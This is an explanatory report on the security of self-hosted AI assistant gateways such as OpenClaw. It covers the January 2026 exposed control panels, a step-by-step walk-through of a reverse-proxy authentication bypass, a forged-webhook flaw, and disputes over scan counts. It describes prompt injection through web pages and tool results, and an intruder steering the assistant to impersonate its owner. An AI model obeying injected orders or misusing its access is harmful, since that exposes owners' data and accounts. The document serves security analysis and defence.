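# Internet-exposed gateways and default permissions of self-hosted AI assistants

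## What a self-hosted assistant is and how its gateway works

A self-hosted AI assistant is a program that its owner installs on a personal computer or a rented server and leaves running day and night. It connects a large language model to the owner's chat apps and to a set of tools, so that a message from a phone can make the program read a file, open a web page, run a command or write to someone else. "Self-hosted" refers to the connecting program and its data, while the model often runs elsewhere. The programming tutorial site freeCodeCamp lists Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini among the models an owner can use, alongside models that run on the owner's own hardware. With a cloud model, everything the program sends to the model leaves the owner's machine.

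OpenClaw made this kind of software famous. According to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report from the internet-scanning company Censys, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude; it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week. The project passed 100,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within its first week, according to freeCodeCamp, and people took notice when the developer AJ Stuyvenberg described how the assistant had handled several days of email with car dealers and got $4,200 off the price. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes a long-running process similar to OpenClaw's for Hermes, an assistant that connects to more than 20 messaging platforms.

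### The gateway and what connects to it

That long-running process is the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one gateway per machine, which holds all the chat connections (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage). The owner controls it through a desktop app, a command-line tool or a web control panel called the Control UI. Phones and other computers can join as "nodes" and give the assistant access to their camera, screen or location. A paired Mac can also run commands for the gateway. Apps, the control panel and nodes all connect to the gateway over a WebSocket, which stays open so that either end can send data at any time.

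### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner writes on WhatsApp: "Check how much my phone bill is this month." freeCodeCamp uses this example.

The gateway first checks whether it accepts messages from the sender. It then converts the message into a common format, transcribing it if it is a voice note, and adds it to the conversation's queue. Each conversation has only one run at a time, because simultaneous runs could overwrite each other's history.

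The gateway then prepares the model's input, a step engineers call context assembly. The model has no information about the owner or earlier messages unless the gateway supplies it, so the gateway combines standing instructions, the chat history and a short list of the available skills (add-ons of instructions and scripts) into one long text. It sends this text to the model with descriptions of the tools that the owner's settings permit. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same account, based on a reading of OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026.

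The model produces either an ordinary reply or a structured request to use a tool with certain arguments. If it requests a tool, the software checks that the arguments have the right form, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. For the phone bill, the software repeats this loop to open the phone company's website in a browser, log in with stored credentials, find the billing page and read the balance. When the model produces an ordinary reply, the gateway sends it over WhatsApp and saves the exchange.

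The model only produces text, and other software acts on it, so any firm security limit has to be enforced by that software. Tool results are added to the same running text as the owner's instructions, so the phone company's web page appears next to the owner's question. If the page contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection.

OpenClaw typically runs with the same rights as the user account that started it, as Eykholt and colleagues note, unless the owner confines its tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment. Without a sandbox, an assistant with shell access can do anything the owner could do at the keyboard, including editing its own code and settings. If the account can take administrator rights without a password, the assistant can also change other users' passwords.

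All of this can happen without the owner present. Scheduled jobs and outside web requests can also start a run, and freeCodeCamp's sample configuration runs the assistant every 30 minutes to check for tasks. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, each attempt by a model can run for up to 48 hours by default.

### Where keys, logs and memory sit

The assistant stores nearly all its data in one hidden folder in the owner's home directory, `~/.openclaw`. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells owners to assume that anything in this folder may hold secrets. The main settings file can contain the gateway password. A subfolder keeps the credentials for WhatsApp and other channels, and a small database for each agent holds the logins for model providers and full transcripts. Transcripts can include pasted passwords, file contents and command output. Older installations kept them as separate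 text files in the same folder, and one passage of the page still describes them that way. According to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's security guide, the gateway writes its running log to a temporary directory outside the folder.

The assistant stores its long-term memory as plain text. A file named MEMORY.md holds lasting facts about the owner, and a folder beside it holds daily notes. The owner can easily read what the assistant has recorded, but so can a thief who gets access to the files. The assistant also uses these files in later runs, so anyone who can edit them can influence what it does.

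File permissions keep other accounts on the machine out of the folder, but they don't stop programs that run under the owner's account, including the assistant.

### Port 18789, loopback and the control panel

A program that accepts network connections listens on a numbered port at one or more addresses. OpenClaw's gateway uses port 18789 by default, for both the control panel's web page and the WebSocket connections.

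The address a gateway listens on matters more than its port number. 127.0.0.1, called loopback or localhost, exists only inside the machine, so a gateway listening there can take connections only from programs on the same computer. A gateway listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the machine is on. For a laptop behind a home router, that is usually the household Wi-Fi. For a rented server with a public address and no firewall, it is the entire internet. A container, which is a packaged environment with its own network, has a separate loopback from the host's, so a gateway inside one has to listen more widely before even its owner can reach it from outside the container. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that traffic to ports that Docker, the common container software, publishes can bypass the host's ordinary firewall rules. A gateway may therefore be exposed to the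 internet even if its owner has set up a firewall.

An exposed instance is a gateway that responds to connections from the public internet, whether or not it requires a password. The term therefore includes gateways that a stranger cannot get into.

According to OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide, the panel's functions include chat, channels, sessions, scheduled jobs, skills, configuration, logs and command approval. A stranger who gets in with full rights can read the owner's conversations, change the settings and give the assistant orders in the owner's place.

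### The token and the two kinds of pairing

The gateway token, a secret string that a client presents when it connects, controls access to that panel. OpenClaw's setup normally generates a token, but an owner can choose a password instead. The token is separate from the API keys that the gateway stores for model providers and other services, though someone who has the token may well be able to get those keys too. OpenClaw gives full rights to a program that presents the token over the gateway's web interface, even if the program requests narrower ones.

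A new browser or device usually needs more than the token to connect. It must also go through device pairing, in which it creates a cryptographic key, uses it to sign a challenge from the gateway, and waits for the owner's approval. The gateway then issues the device its own token for later visits. OpenClaw starts pairing only after the token check, so a stranger without the token can't reach that step. The gateway can skip the wait for approval when a connection comes directly from the same machine. This saves the owner a step, but it means the protection from pairing depends heavily on how the gateway tells local connections from remote ones.

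OpenClaw also uses the word "pairing" for people. An unknown person who messages the assistant on WhatsApp normally gets a short code that expires after an hour, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. Approval lets that person instruct the assistant, but OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* states that it does not give them their own isolated environment.

### Reaching a gateway from elsewhere

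The owner of an assistant on a rented server needs some way to reach its control panel.

- **SSH tunnel.** SSH is the standard encrypted way to log in to a remote machine. One command makes port 18789 on the owner's laptop lead to port 18789 on the server's loopback address. The owner opens the panel as if the gateway ran on the laptop, and the gateway never listens on a public address.
- **Private network.** A VPN joins the owner's devices into a network that outsiders cannot see. OpenClaw's documentation favours Tailscale, a commercial product of this type, which can pass traffic to a gateway that still listens only on loopback.
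- **Reverse proxy.** A web server such as nginx or Caddy takes requests from outside and hands them on to the gateway, often on the same machine. Organisations use this to put their own login page in front.

The proxy is the easiest of these to get wrong. When it runs on the same machine as the gateway, every visitor's request reaches the gateway from 127.0.0.1, because the proxy opens the last connection. A gateway that checked only the address would mistake a remote stranger for the local owner. (A request through an SSH tunnel also arrives from loopback, but its sender has already logged in to the server.) Proxies therefore attach a header that records the visitor's real address, and the owner lists the trusted proxies in the gateway's settings. Under OpenClaw's current rules, a forwarded request from a proxy that is not on the list is never treated as local. A visitor can still send a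 forged header through a trusted proxy, so the owner has to configure the proxy to overwrite any address header the visitor sends instead of adding to it.

Users can also open the port directly to the internet, but OpenClaw advises against it. It reserves any public access for rare, high-risk deployments reachable only through a proxy that checks identities.

### One trusted operator

The arrangement relies on its users being trusted. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's security guide assumed "one trusted operator boundary per gateway", meaning a personal assistant with one user. The current page, OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, extends this to a single operator or a team whose members trust each other.

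A gateway does little to separate its users from one another. Anyone who can message an assistant can use its tools, so if a whole office can write to it on Slack, anyone there can ask it to read a file or run a command that its settings allow. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read the transcripts of other users on the same gateway. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate accounts or on separate machines.

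OpenClaw's developers do not count it as a vulnerability when hostile users who share a gateway spy on one another, or when prompt injection makes the assistant misuse powers it already had without breaking through a login, a policy or a sandbox. The project's security policy also lists as out of scope any attack that needs write access to the assistant's own folder, any use that the documentation advises against, and "Public Internet Exposure".

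Excluding prompt injection is defensible as a rule for sorting bug reports. Nobody has solved the problem, as OpenClaw concedes, and a project that logged every successful attack as a new flaw would keep recording the same one. But the exclusion does not reduce the harm to owners, who have to prevent it by manually restricting senders, tools and files. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that owners can do this well. The rules apply to the whole installation, the agent, the session and the tool, with complicated precedence among them, and an owner can write a policy that passes an audit but does not do what they intended.

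### Who can reach it, and what it can then do

Every case that follows concerns who can reach the gateway and what the assistant can do once someone or something directs it. The bind address, firewall, token and pairing affect who can reach the gateway, while tool permissions, the sandbox and the host account's rights affect what the assistant can do. OpenClaw recommends settling access and then permissions, in about that order, before designing on the assumption that an attacker can manipulate the model.

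Restricting who can reach the gateway does not make broad permissions safe. A gateway can listen only on loopback, require a strong token and accept messages only from its owner, and its assistant will still read email from strangers. An assistant that reads such email, holds private data and can send messages out has the combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta. Conversely, a stranger who gets into the panel of an assistant with no shell access and only one throwaway account gains comparatively little.

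Written instructions are a weak way to limit what an assistant does. freeCodeCamp's tutorial has the owner type rules into a text file, such as never making a payment without confirmation, and calls them hard boundaries that the agent will not cross. OpenClaw describes such text as "soft guidance only" and leaves enforcement to the software around the model. Its developers acted on that view in version 2026.4.23, according to a security advisory in the public vulnerability database OSV (2026). They changed the tool that lets the assistant edit the gateway's settings, replacing a list of prohibited changes with a short list of permitted ones, because the model "is not a trusted principal".

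## The open control panels found in January 2026

In January 2026, while OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, Jamieson O'Reilly searched the internet for its control panels. O'Reilly is the founder of the security firm Dvuln and a penetration tester, which means companies pay him to break into their systems. He used Shodan, a search engine that connects to addresses across the internet and indexes the responses, and searched for the title of the panel's web page, "Clawdbot Control". According to *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide*, an account by the security vendor Xcitium, he had hundreds of results almost at once.

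O'Reilly published his findings in posts on X and a LinkedIn article. *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), an AppSec Adventures blog summary with the same title as his article, lists what badly configured gateways exposed: API keys, bot tokens (which control accounts such as a Telegram bot), OAuth secrets (which let a program act in someone's account without the password) and even root access. Root is the administrator account on a Linux machine and can read or change anything on it. If the owner starts the gateway as root, anyone who gets into the panel has those rights too.

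According to posts by O'Reilly quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), an intruder could read the assistant's complete configuration file, including every credential in it, and download months of private messages and attachments from every connected platform. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported that this included Signal messages if the owner had connected Signal. Signal encrypts messages in transit between devices, but this doesn't protect the copies that the gateway stores after the assistant receives them.

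O'Reilly warned that an intruder with this access could also message the owner's contacts in the owner's name, join existing conversations, and send data out through the connected accounts, where it would look like normal traffic. The owner might not notice, because the intruder could also filter out incoming messages and alter the assistant's replies before they appeared. O'Reilly didn't report anyone actually doing this. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, accordingly classifies the case as an exercise.

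### Which figures are O'Reilly's

His own figure of "hundreds" counts panels that a search engine could find, and is little evidence of how many a stranger could have entered. The gateway's code that week sent the panel's web page to any browser that requested it, and checked for a token only when the page opened its WebSocket connection. The same search would therefore have found well-protected gateways too.

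The journalist Connor Jones, excerpted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), quotes a researcher who had examined some instances by hand. Of those, the researcher said, "eight were open with no authentication at all", and these gave full access to run commands and view the configuration. The rest had "varying levels of protection".

The figure of 47 properly protected panels is less well sourced. It comes from a secondary account by HackingPassion, which describes the remaining panels as "somewhere in between", consistent with the quotation in Jones's report. If this figure and the count of fully open panels come from the same manual check, O'Reilly examined at least 55 panels, of which at most about one in seven was fully open. Nothing suggests that he chose them at random, so this share can't be applied to the hundreds he didn't examine.

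HackingPassion also credits O'Reilly with finding more than 1,800 panels within seconds, but Jones and Krebs both attribute the word "hundreds" to him. The higher figure is weak evidence for what O'Reilly himself found. It could come from a later search, since the number of installations was growing very fast. Censys counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January with a similar search on page titles.

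The Decoder traces the "over 900" figure to an X user called fmdz, whose scan found 954 instances with open gateway ports, many of them without any authentication. Xcitium includes this number in its account of O'Reilly's search, so readers could easily mistake it for his. Gizmodo reports that researchers at the security company SOC Prime also found "hundreds" of instances with unauthenticated administration ports and unsafe proxy configurations. If SOC Prime is right, the eight O'Reilly found were a small sample of a larger group.

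### One request through the proxy

O'Reilly traced the weakness to reverse proxies, which made every visitor appear to the gateway to be its owner connecting from the same machine. He wrote a fix, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly and Steinberger, 2026), which Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's developer, co-authored. It is timestamped 2:08 a.m. Sydney time on 26 January, when it was still 25 January in Europe. The code from before and after the change is public, so readers can trace a single request through both versions.

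In a hypothetical case, an owner rents a server, leaves the gateway listening on 127.0.0.1, the default, and sets no token or password. To open the panel from a phone, the owner installs nginx on the same server and points a web address at it. A stranger at 203.0.113.10 then opens that address.

1. nginx accepts the stranger's connection and opens a second one, from the server to itself, to reach the gateway. It is set up to add a header, X-Forwarded-For, containing 203.0.113.10.
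2. The gateway looks at where the second connection came from, which is 127.0.0.1. It ignores the header, because the owner hasn't listed nginx as a trusted proxy. It classes the stranger as a local client.
3. The gateway has no token or password to check, so it moves on.
4. The stranger's browser presents a new device key. Because the gateway counts the browser as local, it doesn't insist on a signed challenge and approves the pairing silently.
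5. The stranger has the owner's panel.

So the device check did run, but with nobody on the other side of it.

The rule in step 2 is sensible in most settings, because a visitor can forge a forwarding header. But when the proxy ran on the same machine, the gateway fell back on the local address, the only one it trusted completely. If the proxy had been on another machine, the gateway would have used that machine's address and treated the visitor as remote.

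The setting that lets an owner name a trusted proxy was very new. Nathan Broadbent had added it in *fix: honor trusted proxy client IPs*. The project's security page of 15 January doesn't mention it, so owners had probably had it for less than eleven days. Before that, the pairing step checked only the address of the incoming connection, and no setting could make it use the address of the client behind a proxy.

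Broadbent's change also shows that the gateway already had a stricter test for local requests, which it used when checking logins through Tailscale but not during pairing. Under that test, a request with forwarding headers didn't count as a direct local one.

O'Reilly and Steinberger added a similar rule to pairing. If a forwarding header arrives from a proxy the owner hasn't listed, the gateway now treats the client as remote and logs a warning. If the gateway also has no token or password, it refuses the connection. Their test sends a request marked with the address 203.0.113.10 and checks for the response "gateway auth required".

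The stranger's request therefore ends differently depending on the version and the settings:

| Version and settings | Address the gateway uses | What happens to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair, proxy not listed, no token or password | 127.0.0.1 | Gets in; the gateway approves the new device silently |
| Before the repair, proxy not listed, token set | 127.0.0.1 | Fails without the token |
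| Before or after, proxy listed, no token or password | 203.0.113.10 | Waits for the owner to approve the device |
| After the repair, proxy not listed, no token or password | None; the client counts as remote | The gateway refuses the connection |
| Before or after, proxy listed, password set | 203.0.113.10 | Needs the password, then the owner's approval |

The second row matters to the argument about blame because a token kept strangers out even in the old version. In that case, the proxy removed only the second barrier, so someone who had stolen the token could have added a new device without the owner's approval.

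As the third row shows, the trusted-proxy setting lets the gateway identify callers but doesn't require them to authenticate. The project's new example configuration therefore also sets a password.

The repair also left a gap. The new code detected a proxy by checking for either of two forwarding headers, so it would still have treated requests through a proxy that sent neither as coming from the owner at the machine. The only protection would then have been a token or password.

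### The same assumption in the BlueBubbles plugin

The repair covered connections to the control panel. The same trust in loopback also appeared in an optional plugin for BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessage. BlueBubbles reports each new message to the gateway through a webhook, a web address that one program calls to notify another. An owner could protect the webhook with a password.

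The plugin did not always require the password. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), it treated any request from a loopback address as already authenticated, which behind a proxy again meant every request. A stranger who could reach the proxy could send the gateway fake messages and reactions, and the gateway would accept them as coming from BlueBubbles. Because the stranger wrote the whole notice, they could presumably forge the sender's name too. If so, a fake message could have passed for one from the owner or an approved friend, and the assistant would have acted on it.

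With CVE-2026-29613, unlike with the control panel, an owner could have set a password and still been exposed. That makes the exposure hard to blame on carelessness, although it only affected owners who had installed the plugin and put a proxy in front of the gateway.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.12, and GitLab listed it on 17 February. Its first severity score was 7.5 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker could read confidential data. The security company VulnCheck replaced this with 5.9 on 6 March, according to the change history in NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The new score rates the attack as harder to carry out and treats the damage as tampering, with no loss of confidentiality. That fits forged messages better, but it doesn't account for what an assistant with access to private files might do after reading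 one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 8.2 under a newer version of the same scoring system.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. A second CVE number appears to cover much the same fault. AISLE's *CVE-2026-26316* describes a BlueBubbles flaw patched one version later, in 2026.2.13, and cites one of the same code changes. A count of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities by CVE number should probably treat the two as one.

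A related problem affected owners who had listed their proxy. GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026), published on 26 March, reports that a visitor could put a loopback address into the forwarding header and have the gateway accept it as the visitor's own. Broadbent's January code could have allowed this because it took the first address in the header, and some proxies add the real address after whatever the visitor sent. OpenClaw changed the code in version 2026.3.22.

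### Misconfiguration or unsafe design

The security company Bitdefender called the January exposure "a classic deployment misconfiguration" and pointed out that many instances were properly secured. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online attacks, blamed the software, citing "a stream of security oversights in its design" in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)* (2026). Tenable, another security company, lists both causes as separate problems: owners left the panel public without a password, and the software had a flaw in how it handled local connections.

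There is a reasonable case that the owners were at fault. The gateway listened only on loopback by default, and its documentation recommended an SSH tunnel for remote use. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), as it stood on 15 January, told anyone with a proxy in front of the gateway to use a token or password. The setup wizard created a token by default. An owner who kept these defaults and followed this advice would have kept out the stranger in the example.

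But an owner could also have read that page carefully and still made this mistake. It said that with the loopback setting, "only local clients can connect". It told owners never to expose a gateway without authentication on 0.0.0.0, but the owner with nginx had not done that, since the gateway was still on loopback. The advice about proxies was in a passage on Tailscale's login headers, where an owner who didn't use Tailscale had little reason to look. Until O'Reilly and Steinberger added a warning about unlisted proxies, the built-in security audit did not detect the problem either, because its check for missing authentication applied only to gateways that listened beyond loopback.

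Whether authentication was "off by default" depends on how the owner installed the program. Ariel Fogel and Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar write without qualification in *Caught in the Wild* (2026) that the gateway had authentication disabled by default until late January. The 15 January page supports this only for owners who skipped the wizard or later removed the token. According to the page, the wizard "now" generates a token, which suggests that earlier versions didn't. The project had been public since November, so some owners may have followed the official setup and ended up without a token.

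When a panel stood open through a proxy, the exposure is better described as a design flaw than as a misconfiguration. The owner had left out a token, but the software then gave strangers full access, even though its documentation described the setting as local-only. Misconfiguration is the fairer word when an owner deliberately opened a panel to every network without a password, despite an explicit warning. It is unclear how many of the eight open panels fall into each group. HackingPassion blames the proxy fault and asserts that most deployments run behind a proxy, but gives no count.

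O'Reilly's position is between the two camps. He told 404 Media that misplaced trust in proxies had caused problems in ordinary software for decades and that even experienced developers overlook it. He advised owners to put the panel behind proper authentication and keep it off the public internet. According to AppSec Adventures' summary of his article, he also called for better defaults.

Steinberger did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but O'Reilly said Steinberger took the reports seriously, with "no ego about it", and started on fixes immediately. The changelog lists the January repair as hardening, while its title calls the problem an authentication bypass, which is closer to an admission of fault. OpenClaw still lets the gateway approve direct loopback connections automatically. That trust mattered later, when it turned out that web pages in the owner's browser could connect.

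## How many gateways are reachable from the internet

O'Reilly's January search found hundreds of control panels. By mid-February, published counts of exposed gateways ranged from under 5,000 to over 135,000, and one public list later carried a claimed total of more than 600,000. Rapid adoption explains part of that range, but the scanners also looked for different traits and differed in what they counted as one instance. The most useful series comes from one company, Censys, which counted 21,639 at the end of January, 85,478 in early April, and over 54,000 in figures published in October. No scan with a published method has measured how many of these gateways a stranger could enter.

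### How a scanner recognises a gateway

A scan first tries to connect to a chosen port at every public address. According to Cruz in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, the security company Bitsight built a probe for OpenClaw's default port, 18789, that could cover the whole internet in a few hours. A response shows only that some program is listening, and it may not be OpenClaw, so the scanner then requests a page and looks for a fingerprint, a trait that identifies OpenClaw's panel.

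The page title is the easiest fingerprint to use, and a scanner can search for it on any port. The title changed from "Clawdbot Control" to "Moltbot Control" to "OpenClaw Control" as the project changed names, so a search has to include all three. On 31 January, Censys searched for only the two older titles, although Bitsight had seen the first panels with the new title the day before, so Censys's count of 21,639 is probably a slight undercount. A title search also misses panels whose owners have edited the title or put a separate login page in front.

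Scanners can also compare the small icon that a browser shows beside the title. They reduce the icon file to a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and search for the same hash elsewhere. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, the source of the most widely repeated February figures, relied on this method. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a review of the study against OpenClaw's code, looked up three of the hashes. Two matched the project's current files, and the third dated from the Moltbot period.

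Anything that serves the same icon will match, including decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. SecurityScorecard says its results include no test instances or decoys but does not explain how it ruled them out. Cruz quotes researchers who had put a decoy on port 18789.

Some gateways that encrypt their own web traffic can be identified by a name such as "Clawdbot" in their certificates. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), which compares seven kinds of fingerprint, found only 189 gateways this way because few used encryption on OpenClaw's own ports.

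Hunt.io's comparison also shows how much the choice of port matters. Its title search covered every port and returned 17,590 results. Its search on response headers (the technical lines a web server sends before a page) covered only ports 18789 and 18791 and returned 8,260. The port limit explains the gap, because the title search returned almost the same number, 8,258, on port 18789 alone. More than half of the panels answered on other ports, including 5,263 on port 80 and 3,299 on port 443, the standard web ports, often behind reverse proxies. Bitsight's daily scan covered only port 18789, so it would have missed any panel that answered only on other ports.

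The lowest count came from Shodan, the search engine O'Reilly had used. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reported 4,765 results on 12 February, three days after SecurityScorecard had announced 40,214. Shodan's count was probably lower because a search of this kind finds only services whose responses include the software's name (CyberDesserts, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026).

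### What counts as one instance

Suppose an owner rents one server, leaves port 18789 open, and also runs nginx in front of the gateway on ports 80 and 443. The panel's page then appears on all three ports at the same address. A scanner records this one gateway as three instances if it counts responses, or as one if it counts addresses.

The difference between counting instances and counting addresses matters most for SecurityScorecard's figures. On 9 February, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gave the company's count as 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, or 1.4 instances per address. A news report later that day, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, put the count above 135,000. But SecurityScorecard's revised study, from the same week, gives only 42,900 addresses. If the two figures describe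 the same gateways, there are about three instances per address, and SecurityScorecard doesn't explain why. The address count better indicates how many machines were involved, although one machine can run several gateways.

SecurityScorecard's count rose from 24,034 to 40,214 within a day, but a change of method could account for the whole increase. The lower figure came from a title search and the higher one from an icon search. By the end of that day, only 23,505 instances showed an active panel, slightly fewer than the title search had found at the start. SecurityScorecard described the count as growing while its researchers watched, and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* repeated that description.

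Bitsight provides better evidence of growth because it used the same probe every day. It saw a 177% rise between 27 and 28 January. Its headline figure of more than 30,000 is higher than the number online on any single day because it covers every distinct instance seen over 13 days. A gateway that ran for one afternoon counts as much as one that stayed up throughout, and a server that came back with a new address may count twice.

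### The published counts

The later figures come from scanners and secondary reports. CyberDesserts, a security blog, ran its own query on Censys's data. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's article for the news site Axios, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), report Censys's figures for spring and summer. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* give totals from public lists of exposed gateways. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify AI agents, repeats a total from other reports.

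| Date (2026) | Source | Count | Unit and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Censys, in Help Net Security | 2 | Exposed panels |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Instances matching two older page titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances, cumulative, port 18789 only |
| 3 February (published) | Hunt.io | 17,590 | Search results by page title, all ports |
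| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses | Instances, mainly by icon |
| 9 February, later | SecurityScorecard, in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* | Over 135,000 | Instances |
| Same week | SecurityScorecard | 42,900 | Addresses |
| 12 February | Mynavi News | 4,765 | Shodan search results |
| Late March | *ASTELD* | Over 500,000 | Instances, from secondary reports of "live checks" |
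| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances that Censys labels OpenClaw, four ports only |
| 7 April | Censys, in Help Net Security | 85,478 | Exposed panels |
| Undated | AI Insight Log | 250,586 | Entries in a public list |
| Undated | fanweixiao | 605,904 | Entries in a public list |
| 13 October (published) | Censys, in Sabin | Over 54,000 | Exposed panels |

The watchboard totals deserve little weight. The total of 605,904 is seven times Censys's April count, and the page gives no scanning method and advertises a company that sells secure hosting for agents. The page labels its entries as active, but the list that AI Insight Log describes has a separate column for whether each gateway is active. This suggests that such lists keep entries after a gateway goes offline, in which case their totals would never fall.

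The half million in *ASTELD* is hard to reconcile with the 63,070 that CyberDesserts found at about the same time. *ASTELD* also reports 15,000 directly exploitable instances and 30,000 with serious risks. These two figures look very similar to SecurityScorecard's and Bitsight's February numbers, so the paper may be combining measurements made weeks apart.

Even careful scanning companies sometimes revise their counts. In a preview of its annual survey, Censys (2026) reported about 183,000 addresses exposing AI tools of all kinds in October 2025. The published survey gives 164,088 for the same month, about 10% fewer, even though it covers one more product.

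Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet daily, covers 15 tools for automated hacking in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), but OpenClaw is not among them. The roughly 4,200 instances it reports for 23 November therefore cannot be used to check estimates of the number of OpenClaw gateways.

### Exposed is not the same as open

Censys didn't give a percentage, but it found that most of the panels it saw on 31 January required a token before a visitor could see or use anything in them. This is the most important caveat for every number in the table. Like O'Reilly's search, these scans also picked up well-protected gateways, because the panel's page loaded before the token check.

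To find out which gateways lack protection, a researcher has to try connecting without a token. That comes close to breaking in, and may be illegal in many countries without the owner's permission. Bitsight avoided it and ran its demonstrations on its own installation. The remaining evidence is O'Reilly's manual check of a small number of panels, which found eight fully open, and the login status in the watchboard's records, which is given without an explanation of how it was determined.

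SecurityScorecard's revised study nevertheless refers to 42,900 addresses with panels offering "full system access". The phrase could describe what an intruder can do after getting in, but the study doesn't show that a visitor could get past the login. Sabin is more careful about Censys's October figures, noting that they don't show whether the systems are open to attack.

A token doesn't guarantee safety either. Cruz found that the gateway accepted the single letter "a" as a token, which an attacker could guess immediately. The setup wizard would have generated a far stronger token, but nobody has published figures on how many owners chose their own.

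### How many could attackers take over

Much of the February coverage concerned remote code execution. Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on the first edition of SecurityScorecard's study, says that 12,812 instances were open to it and that 63% of observed deployments were vulnerable. These figures are inconsistent, because 12,812 is 32% of the 40,214 instances and 45% of the 28,663 addresses. A share of 63% would require a total of about 20,300, which appears in neither edition's figures.

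The 63% may instead have covered gateways with any kind of known problem. Infosecurity Magazine also lists 1,493 instances with known vulnerabilities and 549 with links to earlier breaches. Adding these to the 12,812 gives 14,854, which is 63% of the 23,505 active panels. SecurityScorecard published many totals, so the match could easily be a coincidence. It described no such calculation, and adding the groups would count some gateways more than once.

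News outlets attached the 63% figure to whichever number was nearest. SiliconANGLE (2026) put it directly after the figure of 12,812 and the number of addresses. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* reported that about 63% of deployments appeared open to takeover "without user interaction".

SecurityScorecard's revised edition gives a lower share, 35.4%, and this one can be checked by dividing 15,200 vulnerable instances by 42,900 addresses. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, a follow-up from the same week, also uses 35.4%. This figure should replace the 63% in claims about remote code execution, although dividing instances by addresses is not quite sound if some addresses have several instances.

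Even the lower figure is not a count of gateways that an attacker could take over through an open port. Of the three flaws the study names, CVE-2026-25253 requires the owner to click a malicious link, which contradicts TechRadar's wording, and it works even on gateways that listen only on loopback. CVE-2026-25157 is in the Mac app, and CVE-2026-24763 lets commands escape from the Docker sandbox. All three are serious, but closing the port would not by itself fix any of them. Finding an old version in a scan is a reason to update it, but is much weaker evidence that an attacker could get in through the port.

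Hunt.io called all of its more than 17,500 results vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253. It describes the flaw as an unprotected web address from which anyone could download the gateway's stored keys, whereas SecurityScorecard and the independent review describe it as token theft through a link. Hunt.io also mistakes Clawdbot and Moltbot, which are earlier names for OpenClaw, for separate offshoots. These points cast doubt on its vulnerability claim but not on its scan counts.

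SecurityScorecard's links to earlier breaches need similar care. The number of linked instances rose from 549 in the first edition to 53,300 in the revised one, which is more than the number of addresses in that edition. In one passage, SecurityScorecard says a link means that the environment had already been compromised or associated with malicious activity. Elsewhere it says that the hosting organisation had appeared in breach records. For a gateway on a rented server, that could mean only that the large cloud company hosting it, or another of that company's customers, once had a breach. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that SecurityScorecard had found intruders' activity "already occurring", but the links don't support that.

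### Whether exposure fell in the spring

CyberDesserts compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 reachable gateways with its own count of 63,070 from 31 March and reported a fall of roughly 53%. It attributed the fall to public warnings, patches, firewalls and owners moving their gateways back to loopback. The blog argued that the two counts were comparable because both scanners identify the application from its responses.

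SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and CyberDesserts' 63,070 can't be compared directly because they use different units. SecurityScorecard counted instances, and there seem to have been several per address. CyberDesserts describes its results as hosts, nearly all on a single port. Compared with the 42,900 addresses SecurityScorecard found, 63,070 would be a rise of 47%.

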